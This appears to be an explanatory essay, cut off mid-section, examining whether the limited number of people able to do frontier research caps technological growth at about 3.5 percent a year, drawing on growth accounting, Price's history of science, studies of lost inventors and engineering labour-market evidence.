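# Does the supply of capable people cap technological growth at a few percent a year?

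## What would a 3.5 percent ceiling on technological growth mean?

Technological growth is the yearly percentage rise in what a given amount of labour and capital can produce. If the same workforce with the same machines produces 2 percent more this year than last, technology has grown by 2 percent. Much of that rise comes from research and engineering, which only a small minority of workers do. The hypothesis is that technology cannot grow faster than about 3.5 percent a year for long, because too few people are able to do this work.

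Spelled out, the hypothesis has four premises:

1. Only a limited fraction of the population could do frontier engineering or research, even with training. Call this fraction the capable share.
2. The pace of technological progress depends on how many of these people actually do such work.
3. Nothing else can take their place, whether money, equipment or machines that think.
4. The limit that results is near 3.5 percent a year.

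The first three premises imply at most that a ceiling exists, and only the fourth gives a number. That number could be wrong even if the other premises hold, and the true ceiling could be 2 percent or 10. Someone could also reject only the third premise, and hold that human talent has limited technological growth so far but will stop doing so once machines can do research.

The capable share also differs from research intensity, the fraction of workers who do research and development today. If research intensity is well below the capable share, a country that wants faster progress can recruit more researchers, and it is not yet close to the supposed limit.

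### What 3.5 percent compounds to

At 3.5 percent a year, a quantity doubles in about 20 years and grows 31-fold in a century. At 2 percent, it doubles in 35 years and grows about 7-fold in a century. Growth in the United States has been close to the second rate. Real output per person rose by a factor of 7.6 between 1904 and 2004, according to *Economic Growth II*, a set of textbook lecture slides. If it had grown at 3.5 percent a year, Americans in 2004 would have been about four times as rich as they were.

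Ten years of growth at 3 percent add 34 percent, and ten years at 3.5 percent add 41 percent, a difference that a single recession could hide. Over a century, the same rates produce 19-fold and 31-fold growth. Distinguishing a 3.5 percent ceiling from a 3 percent ceiling therefore requires several decades of data from an economy that grows as fast as its ceiling allows throughout.

### Growth of what?

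People who quote growth rates may mean any of four quantities, and 3.5 percent is ordinary for one of them but extraordinary for another.

Total output, or real GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. World output grew by an average of 3.5 percent a year in 2024–25, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). The IMF gives an average of 3.7 percent for 2000–19, so if the ceiling applied to world output, growth would already have averaged slightly above it for two decades. American output grew by about 3.4 percent a year from 1870 to 1984, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Technology and Economics* (1991).

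Growth of 3.5 percent a year would be high for output per person, which grows more slowly than total output because part of any rise in total output comes from population growth. *Growth*, a graduate textbook chapter by Boppart and Klenow, puts the American rate of growth in output per person at about 1.5 percent a year over two centuries. The Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Growth of the U.S. Economy* puts it at 1.8 percent over 125 years. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, note that the trend rate in the world's leading economy has never passed 3 percent.

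Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the closest measure of technological growth as defined above. It is the output growth left after subtracting growth in labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent with a weight of 0.7, and capital by 3 percent with a weight of 0.3. Labour then accounts for 0.7 points and capital for 0.9, which leaves TFP growth of 1.4 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates US growth from scientific and technological progress at 1 percent a year. From that rate, technological growth could more than triple before it reached a 3.5 percent ceiling.

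However, TFP is an imperfect measure of technology. Greenwood and Jovanovic object that the standard accounting framework, which the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957, shows technological progress as dormant after 1973, in the years of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet. They also note that capital goods became about 4 percent a year cheaper relative to consumer goods over the postwar period, a sign that machines were steadily improving. If TFP misses this kind of improvement, true technological growth is somewhat above 1 percent, but this evidence alone doesn't show by how much.

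For the performance of a single technology, 3.5 percent a year is near the bottom of the range. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sorts nearly all US patents into technology domains and infers each domain's yearly improvement from how central its patents are on average. The estimates run from 1.9 percent, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 percent, for a branch of network software. Direct measurements can also show fast growth. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year over several decades, according to *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018).

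Chips can improve by 35 percent a year while the economy's technology improves by only 1 percent, partly because chips are a small part of the economy and partly because of weak links. These are tasks that are essential and hard to replace, so the scarcest of them limits total output. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. Speeding up the writing 100-fold might only double the size of this economy, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings. If each activity takes half of all working time and people want the two in fixed proportion, the faster writing cuts the time needed for each bundle of essays and buildings from 1 to 0.505. Output then rises by a factor of 1.98, and no further gain in writing speed could raise that factor above 2.

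Some technologies can therefore improve very fast even if there is a ceiling on technological growth across the whole economy, so rapid progress in one technology does not by itself disprove the ceiling.

### Where the figure may come from

Nobody appears to have published a derivation of the 3.5 percent figure. The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that someone mistook the growth rate of total world or US output for a rate of technological growth.

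That reading would be a mistake, because only about 1 point of the 3.4 percent annual growth in total American output seems to come from technology. About 2 points were growth in output per person, and nearly all the rest was population growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that about half of the 2 percent annual growth per person since the 1950s came from temporary sources. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so the 1-point figure is approximate.

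World growth also includes catch-up growth, in which economies adopt methods already in use elsewhere. This takes much less invention than growth in a frontier economy, which is at the leading edge of technology and must invent in order to advance. In October 2026 the IMF forecast that advanced economies would grow by 2.1 percent in 2026 and emerging and developing ones by 3.7 percent, according to a report for the news agency Xinhua (Geng and Liu, 2026, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*). World growth is an average of the two groups, so it is a poor measure of how fast anyone can invent.

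One published argument gives a ceiling close to 3.5 percent. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a semi-endogenous growth model, in which new ideas get harder to find, so constant growth needs an ever-growing number of researchers. The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, and biology limits how fast a population can grow. Long-run output growth therefore cannot exceed some multiple of the fastest possible population growth, and they put this maximum "on the order of 3% per year".

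This does not establish a ceiling of 3.5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put long-run output growth at about 1.5 times population growth, which looks like a slip, because their equation for capital gives a multiple of 2.4, and capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run of their model. With the larger multiple, a population growing by 3 percent a year would allow output to grow by more than 7 percent. The limit also applies to total output rather than TFP. In the same model, with the same parameter values, TFP grows only as fast as the population, so TFP growth of 3.5 percent would require population growth of 3.5 percent. Most important for the hypothesis, the share of people who do research drops out of the formula, so the long-run rate is limited by how fast the population can grow and is unaffected by how scarce talent is within it.

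Economists also use "sustainable" growth rate to mean the rate at which an economy's productive capacity is expanding, a definition that doesn't involve talent. The Minneapolis Fed's *Expanding the Nation's Productive Capacity* reports a consensus of about 2.5 percent a year for the United States in the mid-1990s. Its own simple method gave 2.1 or 2.3 percent, depending on the prices used to measure output. Such a rate reflects current conditions and would change if technological progress sped up.

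### Ceilings, averages and one-off gains

A growth ceiling is a rate that an economy cannot exceed for decades at a time, and a long period of steady average growth does not show that one exists. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* cites estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong in which world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, or less than 0.1 percent growth a year. Within the last few centuries, the doubling time fell to about 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year. An observer in 1600 could easily have mistaken thousands of years of slow growth for a ceiling. Farming had caused a similar break before industry did, cutting the doubling time from a quarter of a million years to about a thousand, according to rough figures in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

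A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that growth was slow before 1700 because hardly any capable people could read, let alone do research, and that industrial societies have since put them to work. A society can do that only once. This reply may be right, but it depends on how much talent remains unused, which we can't determine from the growth figures alone.

At the other extreme, no positive growth rate can last forever. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10 to the power of 86, while the galaxy has something like 10 to the power of 67 atoms. Physical limits eventually constrain growth in every economy, whatever its supply of engineers, but they don't help us predict growth over the next hundred years.

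The hypothesis also depends on the difference between a level effect and a growth effect. A level effect raises output once and speeds up growth only while the change is under way, whereas a growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. A reform that makes an economy 20 percent more productive over ten years raises growth by about 1.8 points for that decade. Growth then drops back, although the country stays richer than it would have been. Level effects produced the temporary half of American growth since the 1950s, through more schooling per worker, less misallocation of people and capital, and a larger fraction of the population in work. None of these improvements can continue indefinitely. If they are exhausted, Jones's accounting leaves growth of about 1 percent a year per person, and only 0.3 percent in the long run if TFP growth depends entirely on population growth.

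Growth theorists disagree about whether extra researchers have a level effect or a growth effect. In a fully endogenous growth model, a constant number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate, so hiring more of them raises the rate permanently. In a semi-endogenous model, hiring more speeds up growth only temporarily, though technology stays at a higher level afterwards. A fixed pool of capable people would cap the growth rate in the first kind of model. In the second, it would eventually bring growth close to a halt, a much harsher limit than 3.5 percent a year.

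### What would count for and against each premise

A good test of the first premise is how well the added recruits perform when a country trains many more engineers and scientists. The capable share is probably close to used up if each expansion brings in people who do markedly worse at frontier work despite good teaching and pay, but not if the newcomers do about as well as those before them. Large gaps between regions or social classes in who becomes a researcher would also count against the premise, unless the gaps reflected ability more than opportunity.

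The second premise implies that progress speeds up or slows down with the number of researchers, other things being equal. Evidence on this can be hard to interpret, as transistor research shows. *Is Science Slowing Down?* puts the number of people in the field at eighteen times its 1971 level, while the rate of improvement stayed the same. This could mean that the number of researchers hardly matters, or equally that the problems became so much harder that progress would have collapsed without the extra people. Telling the two apart would take a change in the number of researchers that was not caused by the problems getting harder, such as one due to a wave of migration or a sudden cut in funding.

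If the number of researchers does matter, large accelerations require very large increases in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple model in which technological progress depends only on research effort. For progress to run at ten times the usual pace, effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, ten times its normal rate. The paper adds that hands-on labour and slow experiments, such as human drug trials, would hold progress back further. This suggests a rival explanation for any ceiling. If waiting for experiments limits growth, adding capable people would do little to raise that limit.

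As Erdil and Besiroglu state it, the case for the third premise is that an economy can reinvest its output in more machines, energy or computers but cannot produce more workers in the same way. If that holds for research, doubling research budgets should mostly raise researchers' salaries. Steady growth in what each researcher achieves with better instruments and software would count against the premise, and machines that completed whole projects without a capable person would count against it more. Partial automation is harder to interpret. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks that only humans can do cap research capacity even when computing power is unlimited. People therefore remain the limit in that model as long as any essential task requires them, but the cap rises as machines take over more of those tasks.

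The fourth premise is the easiest to refute, because it would take only one frontier economy whose TFP grew faster than 3.5 percent a year for several decades, provided that the growth was not recovery from a war or a one-off gain. Confirming the premise is much harder. A record in which growth never passed 3 percent is equally consistent with a ceiling at 3.5 percent and one at 5 percent. If the leading economies never tried to put most of their capable people into research, the record is also consistent with no ceiling.

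## How many people are capable of technical work, and how many already do it?

The worry that science will run out of people is older than the 3.5 percent figure. Its best-known source is *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale. Price wrote that the size of science "tends to double within a period of 10 to 15 years" (quoted in Pendlebury, *Science's Go-Go Growth*), or 4.7 to 7.2 percent growth a year, and had done so since the early 18th century. Population took about 50 years to double and national output about 20, according to *Big and Small* (2010).

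This pace produced the often-repeated statistic that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. Price's explanation, reproduced in the Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon*, is that the number of scientists doubles about three times in a scientist's lifetime, so the living outnumber all their predecessors by about seven to one.

The number of scientists cannot grow faster than the population forever. By 1963 scientists and engineers made up about 2 percent of the American labour force, after their numbers had grown by five orders of magnitude. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) quotes Price as saying that two more orders of magnitude would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". Growing from 2 percent of workers to all of them would take 5.6 doublings, or between 56 and 85 years at Price's rates,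 so growth had to slow well before the middle of the 21st century.

Price expected growth to follow an S-curve, rising exponentially at first and then flattening as it neared a limit. Merton and Garfield note in their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, that he stressed this flattening more than the exponential growth before it. He also allowed that growth could swing up and down near the limit, or that some change in conditions could start a new curve. In a talk for *The Chicago lectures*, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might already be close to saturation and were having trouble finding highly talented people.

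The arithmetic is sound, but it does not determine the share of the workforce at which growth must stop. A limit of 3 percent of workers would have been reached almost at once, while a limit of 20 percent would have allowed a tenfold expansion.

Price also thought that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. According to a June 1963 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, he held that it rises only as the square root of the total. Taken literally, the rule means that a field growing from 10,000 scientists to 40,000 would go from 100 good ones to 200. One in 300 of the newcomers would be good, compared with one in 100 of the original members.

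According to the same review, the number of very good scientists doubled in 20 years, a growth rate of 3.5 percent a year. The 3.5 percent figure could come from this, but that is as much a guess as the idea that someone misread a growth rate for total output. Even if it does, the rate would be a poor basis for a ceiling on technology, because Price was describing how fast the number of these scientists had grown until then, and he expected that growth to slow along with the rest.

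Price also calculated that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Tripling the number of good scientists would take nine times as many scientists and therefore 81 times as much money. Research already absorbed about 2 percent of US output, so the new total would exceed everything the country produced. By his calculation, money would limit the growth of American science long before the supply of people did.

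### Sixty years after the forecast

In *The Big Crunch* (1994), the physicist David Goodstein declared that growth had already ended. He pointed out that Price's curve for scientific journals led to a million journals by 2000, when the actual number was about 40,000. He also plotted the number of physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year, which rose from about 10 in 1900 to 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. On the same trend it would have reached about 10,000 by 1994, but it had stayed around 1,000 since 1970.

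The halt in physics was real, but a shortage of capable people probably didn't cause it. When a skill is scarce, employers compete for the people who have it. Goodstein writes that young PhDs could choose among excellent jobs in the 1950s and 1960s, but that in the following decades scientists fought each other for research funds and space in journals.

Other fields kept recruiting. American employers had 55,000 life scientists in 1970 and 226,000 in 2000, according to *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), a study of a large neuroscience conference. That is growth of 4.8 percent a year, within the range Price had observed, during a period when physics did not grow. According to the same study, developed countries had kept research and development spending at 2 to 3 percent of national output since the 1970s. Over this period, budgets seem to have been a tighter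 limit than the supply of capable people.

The cumulative number of scientific publications has also grown, by 5.1 percent a year since 1952, which doubles it every 14 years. This estimate comes from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which combined four databases, one of them going back to the 17th century. An exponential curve fitted the data for science as a whole better than Price's S-curve. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the S-curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential, but a model with a different growth rate for each historical period fitted much better than either.

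Tijssen and colleagues conclude that Price "has been proved wrong", which is fair for the number of publications but too strong for the number of researchers. Between 2000 and 2021, the world's yearly output of papers tripled, while the number of university researchers in the 47 countries they cover only about doubled. The average researcher published 3.3 papers in 2021, up from 2.0 in 2000, and part of that rise may reflect pressure to publish rather than a gain in knowledge.

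The number of researchers therefore grew by roughly 3 percent a year, well below the 4.7 to 7.2 percent that Price saw. The Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* gives a similar rate over a longer period. It estimates from PhDs in five countries, partly by extrapolation, that the number of scientists has doubled about every 18 years since 1961, or grown by 3.9 percent a year. Price was right that growth would slow, but the number of scientists is still growing about three times as fast as the world population.

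### How many researchers there are now

UNESCO's 2021 *Science Report* counted the equivalent of 8.85 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, about 0.12 percent of the population. The number had risen by 13.7 percent in four years, or 3.3 percent a year.

The share of workers who are researchers varies widely between countries. In the early 2020s, South Korea had about 17 researchers per thousand workers, one of the highest rates in the world, while the United States had about 10 and China had between 3 and 4, according to OECD figures. China is catching up. Its number of researchers grew by 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2021, compared with 2.5 percent in the United States, according to Tijssen and colleagues.

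Technical work, broadly defined, employs many more people. The US National Science Foundation counted 24 percent of American workers in the science and technology workforce in 2021. Its definition includes technicians and skilled trades that don't require a degree, so most of these people are not doing work close to frontier research. Some of them might have done such research with a different education, but we can't tell how many from this count.

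South Korea gives a firmer starting point, because it shows that a country can put at least 1.7 percent of its workers into research. If China did the same, it would have about 12.6 million researchers, more than the whole world had in 2018. If every country did, the world's 3.4 billion workers would include about 58 million researchers, six and a half times the 2018 number. If the number of researchers grew by 3.3 percent a year, it would take nearly 60 years to reach 58 million.

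On headcount alone, the pool of capable people is far from exhausted. This calculation assumes that other countries have as large a capable share as South Korea, or could have with equally good schools. It also counts a Korean researcher who makes small improvements to washing machines the same as one who works on a new kind of transistor. Both assumptions matter, and there is some evidence on each.

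### People who could have done research and didn't

If research already employed nearly everyone capable of it, a child's chance of becoming a researcher would depend mostly on ability. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues tested this for inventors by linking patents to tax records for 1.2 million of them, which showed the family backgrounds of many. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

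Some of that gap could come from differences in ability that appear early in life. The team also had mathematics scores for children who had attended school in New York City. Scores in third grade, at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off. Scores from later grades explained more of the gap, which suggests that poorer children fell behind during their school years.

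Where children grew up also made a difference. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors in one technology were more likely to patent in that technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up around women who did so, but the number of male inventors had no such effect on them. These patterns are easier to explain by exposure to inventors than by inborn ability.

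Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. This estimate is best treated as an upper bound, because it doesn't account for differences between the groups in interests or early ability, or for the work the new inventors would otherwise have done. But even half that figure would mean twice as many inventors without any population growth.

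Women are the largest missing group. The economist Jean-Félix Brouillette found from patent records that women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. He estimates that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise American economic growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. That would be a large gain relative to technological growth of about 1 percent a year, but it would close only a small part of the gap between 1 percent and 3.5 percent.

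In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow (2019) study occupations beyond research. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. The economists assume that inborn talent for each occupation is equally common in every group, so they attribute large gaps in who holds which job to discrimination, unequal schooling or social norms. Using a model of how people choose occupations, they estimate that falling barriers for women and Black Americans account for 20 to 40 percent of the growth in market output per person over those 50 years.

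Their result covers all occupations, so it is only indirect evidence about how many people could do research. It also depends on the assumption of equal talent, which they don't test. Still, the change in the professions was much too fast for any change in ability to explain it. As late as 1960, a rich country with some of the world's best universities was keeping much of its talent out of skilled work, so an estimate of the capable share based on that year's workforce would have been far too low.

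Gains of this kind are level effects, so they will run out eventually. But the supply of capable people can hardly be limiting technological growth now, while so many of them work on something else.

The losses are probably larger outside rich countries. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where scores provide a measure of talent that is comparable across countries. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants with the same score from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. The data include only teenagers whom a national team had already found and trained, so they omit children whom nobody tested.

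China shows how fast a country can move capable people into technical work. Its share of the world's scientific publications rose from less than 3 percent in 2000 to 18 percent in 2021, and it accounted for 36 percent of the growth in the world total, according to Tijssen and colleagues. These numbers somewhat overstate the gain in useful research, because researchers had strong incentives to publish. India has hardly begun to make this shift. Its government counted about 255 researchers per million people in 2017, when South Korea had about 7,500. A thirtyfold difference is very unlikely to reflect how many people in each country could do the work.

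The missing researchers would not be available next year. Someone who left a poor school at 12 is unlikely to become a chip designer at 35, so most of the gain would have to come from people who are still young or not yet born.

### Do later recruits do worse?

The best argument for a talent limit is about the quality of researchers more than their number. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and research already employs the most able 1 percent of people. Expanding it to the top 5 percent would lower researchers' minimum ability from the equivalent of an IQ of 135 to 125, and their average from 140 to 131. There would be five times as many researchers, but all the added ones would fall below the old minimum. If most important discoveries come from a few exceptional people, the expansion would achieve very little.

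How much this matters depends on how many of the people above the bar are already researchers. In the example, all of them are. In reality many are not, so a country can add researchers without lowering the bar by recruiting from groups it used to neglect.

Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poor families are just as scarce among highly cited inventors as among inventors in general. If the barriers kept out only people who would have been mediocre inventors, these groups would be better represented among the highly cited. The United States therefore seems to be losing exceptional inventors at about the same rate as ordinary ones.

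Changes in physics hiring allow a more direct test of Price's claim. American physics departments hired many more people in the early 1960s and then sharply fewer. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted the new assistant professors in PhD-granting departments each year from 1963 to 1975 and checked whether anyone cited their work in their first three years. If the larger intakes had been less able on average, a smaller proportion of them should have produced cited work. The proportion stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer conclude that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter.

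This counts against the first premise, but a single citation in three years is a low standard. Price's square-root rule was about good scientists, and the number of outstanding physicists could have lagged behind while the number of competent ones kept pace. The study also covers only one field in one country, at a time when the departments drew almost entirely on men.

The olympiad data give Price some support. Even among these highly selected teenagers, those who scored higher went on to publish more and were cited more. Differences at the very top of the distribution evidently still matter, and a very good recruit can't replace an exceptional one. If the square-root rule still held and the number of researchers grew by 3 percent a year, the number of good ones would grow by only 1.5 percent.

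There is little sign so far that expanding research has brought in less capable people on average. The evidence is much thinner for the small group at the top, where a talent limit would most likely appear first.

### Fewer people to recruit from

The number of researchers can grow if the population grows or if a larger share of people do research, but population growth is slowing. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. China's population is already falling, and the UN projected that it would drop from 1.4 billion to about 630 million by 2100.

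Several of the countries with the most researchers per worker also have low birth rates. South Korea had a fertility rate of 0.75 children per woman in 2024. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before it, unless immigrants make up the difference. Much of the world's future population growth will be in Africa, where research intensity is lowest, so by the late 21st century a growing share of capable people will be born in places that now train few researchers.

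The economist John Q (2025), in *Will Fewer Kids mean Fewer Scientists*, doubts that a smaller population would matter much. He guesses from the number of Google Scholar profiles that there are about 3 million active researchers today. A world of one billion people, far fewer than the United Nations expects at any point this century, could supply as many if 0.3 percent of them did research. The share rises to about 1 percent if technicians and assistants are included. He adds that finance now employs many people who could do science instead.

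His guess is about a third of UNESCO's count of 8.85 million researchers. To match that count, a world of one billion would need nearly 0.9 percent of its people in research. If about the same fraction of people had jobs as today, that would be about 20 researchers per thousand workers, slightly more than in South Korea. His conclusion still holds with UNESCO's count, but by a much smaller margin.

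Keeping the number of researchers constant is also a modest goal, because their number has grown for as long as anyone has counted them. That growth could continue for about another half-century, even with a constant population, if a rising share of people went into research. After that, if the world had reached South Korea's research intensity and its population were shrinking, the number of researchers could grow only if their share of the population rose above that of today's leading countries.

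## How quickly can engineers and researchers be trained and put to use?

An engineering degree takes about four years, so a country that doubled the size of its engineering schools today would get no extra engineers from the expansion until the early 2030s. Even then the profession would grow slowly, because each year's graduates are few compared with the engineers already at work. Suppose a country has 100,000 engineers, gains 5,000 a year and loses 2 percent a year to retirement. If it doubles its intake of students, it will have 200,000 engineers after about 17 years, instead of 54 with the old intake.

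Such delays slow an expansion of research, but they would support the idea of a growth ceiling only if they also held down the long-run growth rate.

### Shortages that turn into gluts

The training lag can produce cycles in the number of engineers and in their pay. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains how. Suppose demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. Training more engineers takes time, so employers bid up pay and complain of a shortage. Higher pay attracts more students, but when they graduate four years later, employers will hire them all only at lower pay. People then talk of a glut, enrolment falls, and another shortage follows.

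If students respond less strongly to pay than employers do, the swings shrink over time and the market settles with more engineers than before. The economist Richard Freeman applied this model to the American market from 1948 to 1972 in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*.

Students who expect a glut can dampen the cycle, because some of them choose another subject. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model with forward-looking students fits the American data fairly well, and that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive to career prospects". Planning is harder for future PhDs, who must guess the state of the market much further ahead. Immigration shortens the wait, since an engineer who trained abroad can start within about a year.

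How strongly enrolment responds to pay matters more for the hypothesis than the cycles do. If nearly everyone able to become an engineer were already one, higher pay would attract few students who could finish the degree.

### How to tell whether engineers are scarce

Warnings of a shortage are a poor guide to whether one exists. In September 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* described many complaints that there were too few scientists and engineers, at a time when some engineers were losing their jobs in a recession. From 1985, the US National Science Foundation predicted that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers over the next two decades, but by the first half of the 1990s there was a glut, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Marketization and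 Financialization*.

Economists usually test for a shortage of engineers by looking at relative pay. If demand for engineers grows faster than supply, employers compete for them, and their pay rises compared with that of other workers. Blank and Stigler's *Demand and Supply* (1957) is the classic application. It first separates this meaning of "shortage" from two others. Someone may believe that a country needs more engineers than it has, for example to outnumber a rival's, but this is a political goal and cannot be tested by looking at pay. Or the government may hold wages down, as it did during the Second World War, so that employers cannot fill their vacancies at the legal rate.

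Between 1929 and 1954, the median engineer's salary fell by about a third relative to the average earnings of all employees. Meanwhile, engineers' share of the labour force doubled, from 0.47 percent in 1930 to 0.94 percent in 1950. The supply of engineers had evidently grown faster than the demand for them. After the Korean War began, starting salaries for engineering graduates rose by 13 percent in a single year. But from 1950 to 1956 they rose by 51.5 percent, hardly more than the 49.4 percent for graduates in all fields.

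Relative pay would be misleading if employers could agree to keep salaries low. Blank and Stigler thought this unlikely, because engineers changed jobs often and the largest private employer had only about 2 percent of them.

Employers could also get engineers without waiting for new graduates. In a later chapter, *The Supply of Engineers*, Blank and Stigler estimate that about 45 percent of American engineers in 1950 had less than four years of college. Many had learned on the job. Students also responded quickly to changes in pay. In the late 1930s and early 1940s, the engineering fields where pay had risen most gained the largest share of graduates about two years later.

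Blank and Stigler's work contains another possible source for the 3.5 percent figure. Engineers' share of the labour force had doubled every twenty years since 1890, so with a labour force of constant size their number would have grown by "about 3.5 per cent per year". This was a growth rate for engineers, not for technology. Blank and Stigler doubted that it would last, and the share did stop rising around 1970.

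Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found a similar pattern half a century later. Between 2005 and 2014, median pay in most engineering fields barely rose after inflation, despite prominent warnings that the United States had too few engineers. The exception was petroleum engineering, where pay rose sharply, so pay does seem to respond when demand exceeds supply. In 2013, only 38 percent of Americans with an engineering degree worked as engineers. Some of the others managed technical work, but the country had more people trained as engineers than it employed as engineers.

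The test can miss a shortage of good candidates, however. Employers who can't find them may hire weaker ones at the usual salary, as the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* points out. Average pay would then stay flat while the quality of the work declined. Flat pay is therefore good evidence that ordinary engineers are not scarce, but weaker evidence about exceptional ones.

### Does more money buy more research?

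A government can double its research budget in a year, but it may not get twice as much research. The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explained why with a simple identity. If people are the only input to research, spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay:

E = N × w

A 10 percent rise in research spending could pay for 10 percent more researchers, or for the same researchers at 10 percent higher wages. A single firm with a subsidy can always hire more researchers, but if the total number is fixed, they must come from other firms.

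Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of increased federal research spending went into wages. Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised this spending by 11 percent relative to national output. By Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If spending on physicists also grew by 11 percent, the higher pay left room to hire only about 4.5 percent more of them. The journalist Virginia Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay an unlikely explanation.

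Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 additional research projects produced between 67 and 77.

These results mostly concern the short run. The build-up lasted four years, about as long as an engineering degree, so the first students it attracted would have graduated only as it ended. Goolsbee's finding is therefore compatible with Ryoo and Rosen's, because higher pay can draw more students into the profession even though it can't immediately increase the number of trained researchers.

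More recent evidence is more favourable to subsidies. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of OECD countries and French firms that used changes in defence research to isolate the effect of government money. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research, and both employment and labour costs rose. But the study compares industries and firms, so some of the additional researchers may have moved from elsewhere in the economy.

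The same problem affects estimates based on individual employers. The economist Nils Haakon Lehr estimates that a firm that cut its inventors' pay by 10 percent would lose about 26 percent of them. Most of them would presumably go on inventing for someone else, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people higher pay would bring into the profession. Existing scientists are also reluctant to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science*, a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, found that moving a scientist even to a slightly different topic takes substantial funding.

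Romer blamed universities for the slow response. Among white American students, 21 percent entered college intending to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13 percent of graduates had majored in those fields. Grading was probably one reason. In a sample of selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English. Romer argued that science departments had little incentive to teach more students and that other departments would resist giving up staff to them.

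Foreign students responded much more strongly than US citizens when places opened up. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering PhDs that American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners.

A shortage of capable Americans seems an unlikely explanation, because a National Academies panel reported in the mid-1980s that the better engineering schools were turning away well-qualified applicants for lack of room. Britain also managed a much larger expansion. The share of its 24-year-olds with a science or engineering degree rose from 2.9 percent in 1975 to 8.5 percent by the 1990s, when the US share was 5.4 percent.

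Romer therefore proposed to subsidise the supply of scientists and engineers directly. The government would pay universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate, and offer graduate students fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years. He hoped more research could raise American growth by half a percentage point. On his more optimistic assumption about the returns to research, this would take about 500,000 more research workers. The country then took two and a half years to produce that many science and engineering graduates. He did not think talent set a known limit on growth, and wrote that economists have "no way to estimate what the upper bound on the feasible rate" might be.

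### The burden of knowledge

Four years of college may have been enough for an engineer in 1950, but the amount to learn keeps growing. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that this makes each generation of innovators less productive individually. People must learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and narrow specialists need teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin because neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip.

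Jones looked for these changes in US patents from 1975 to 1999:

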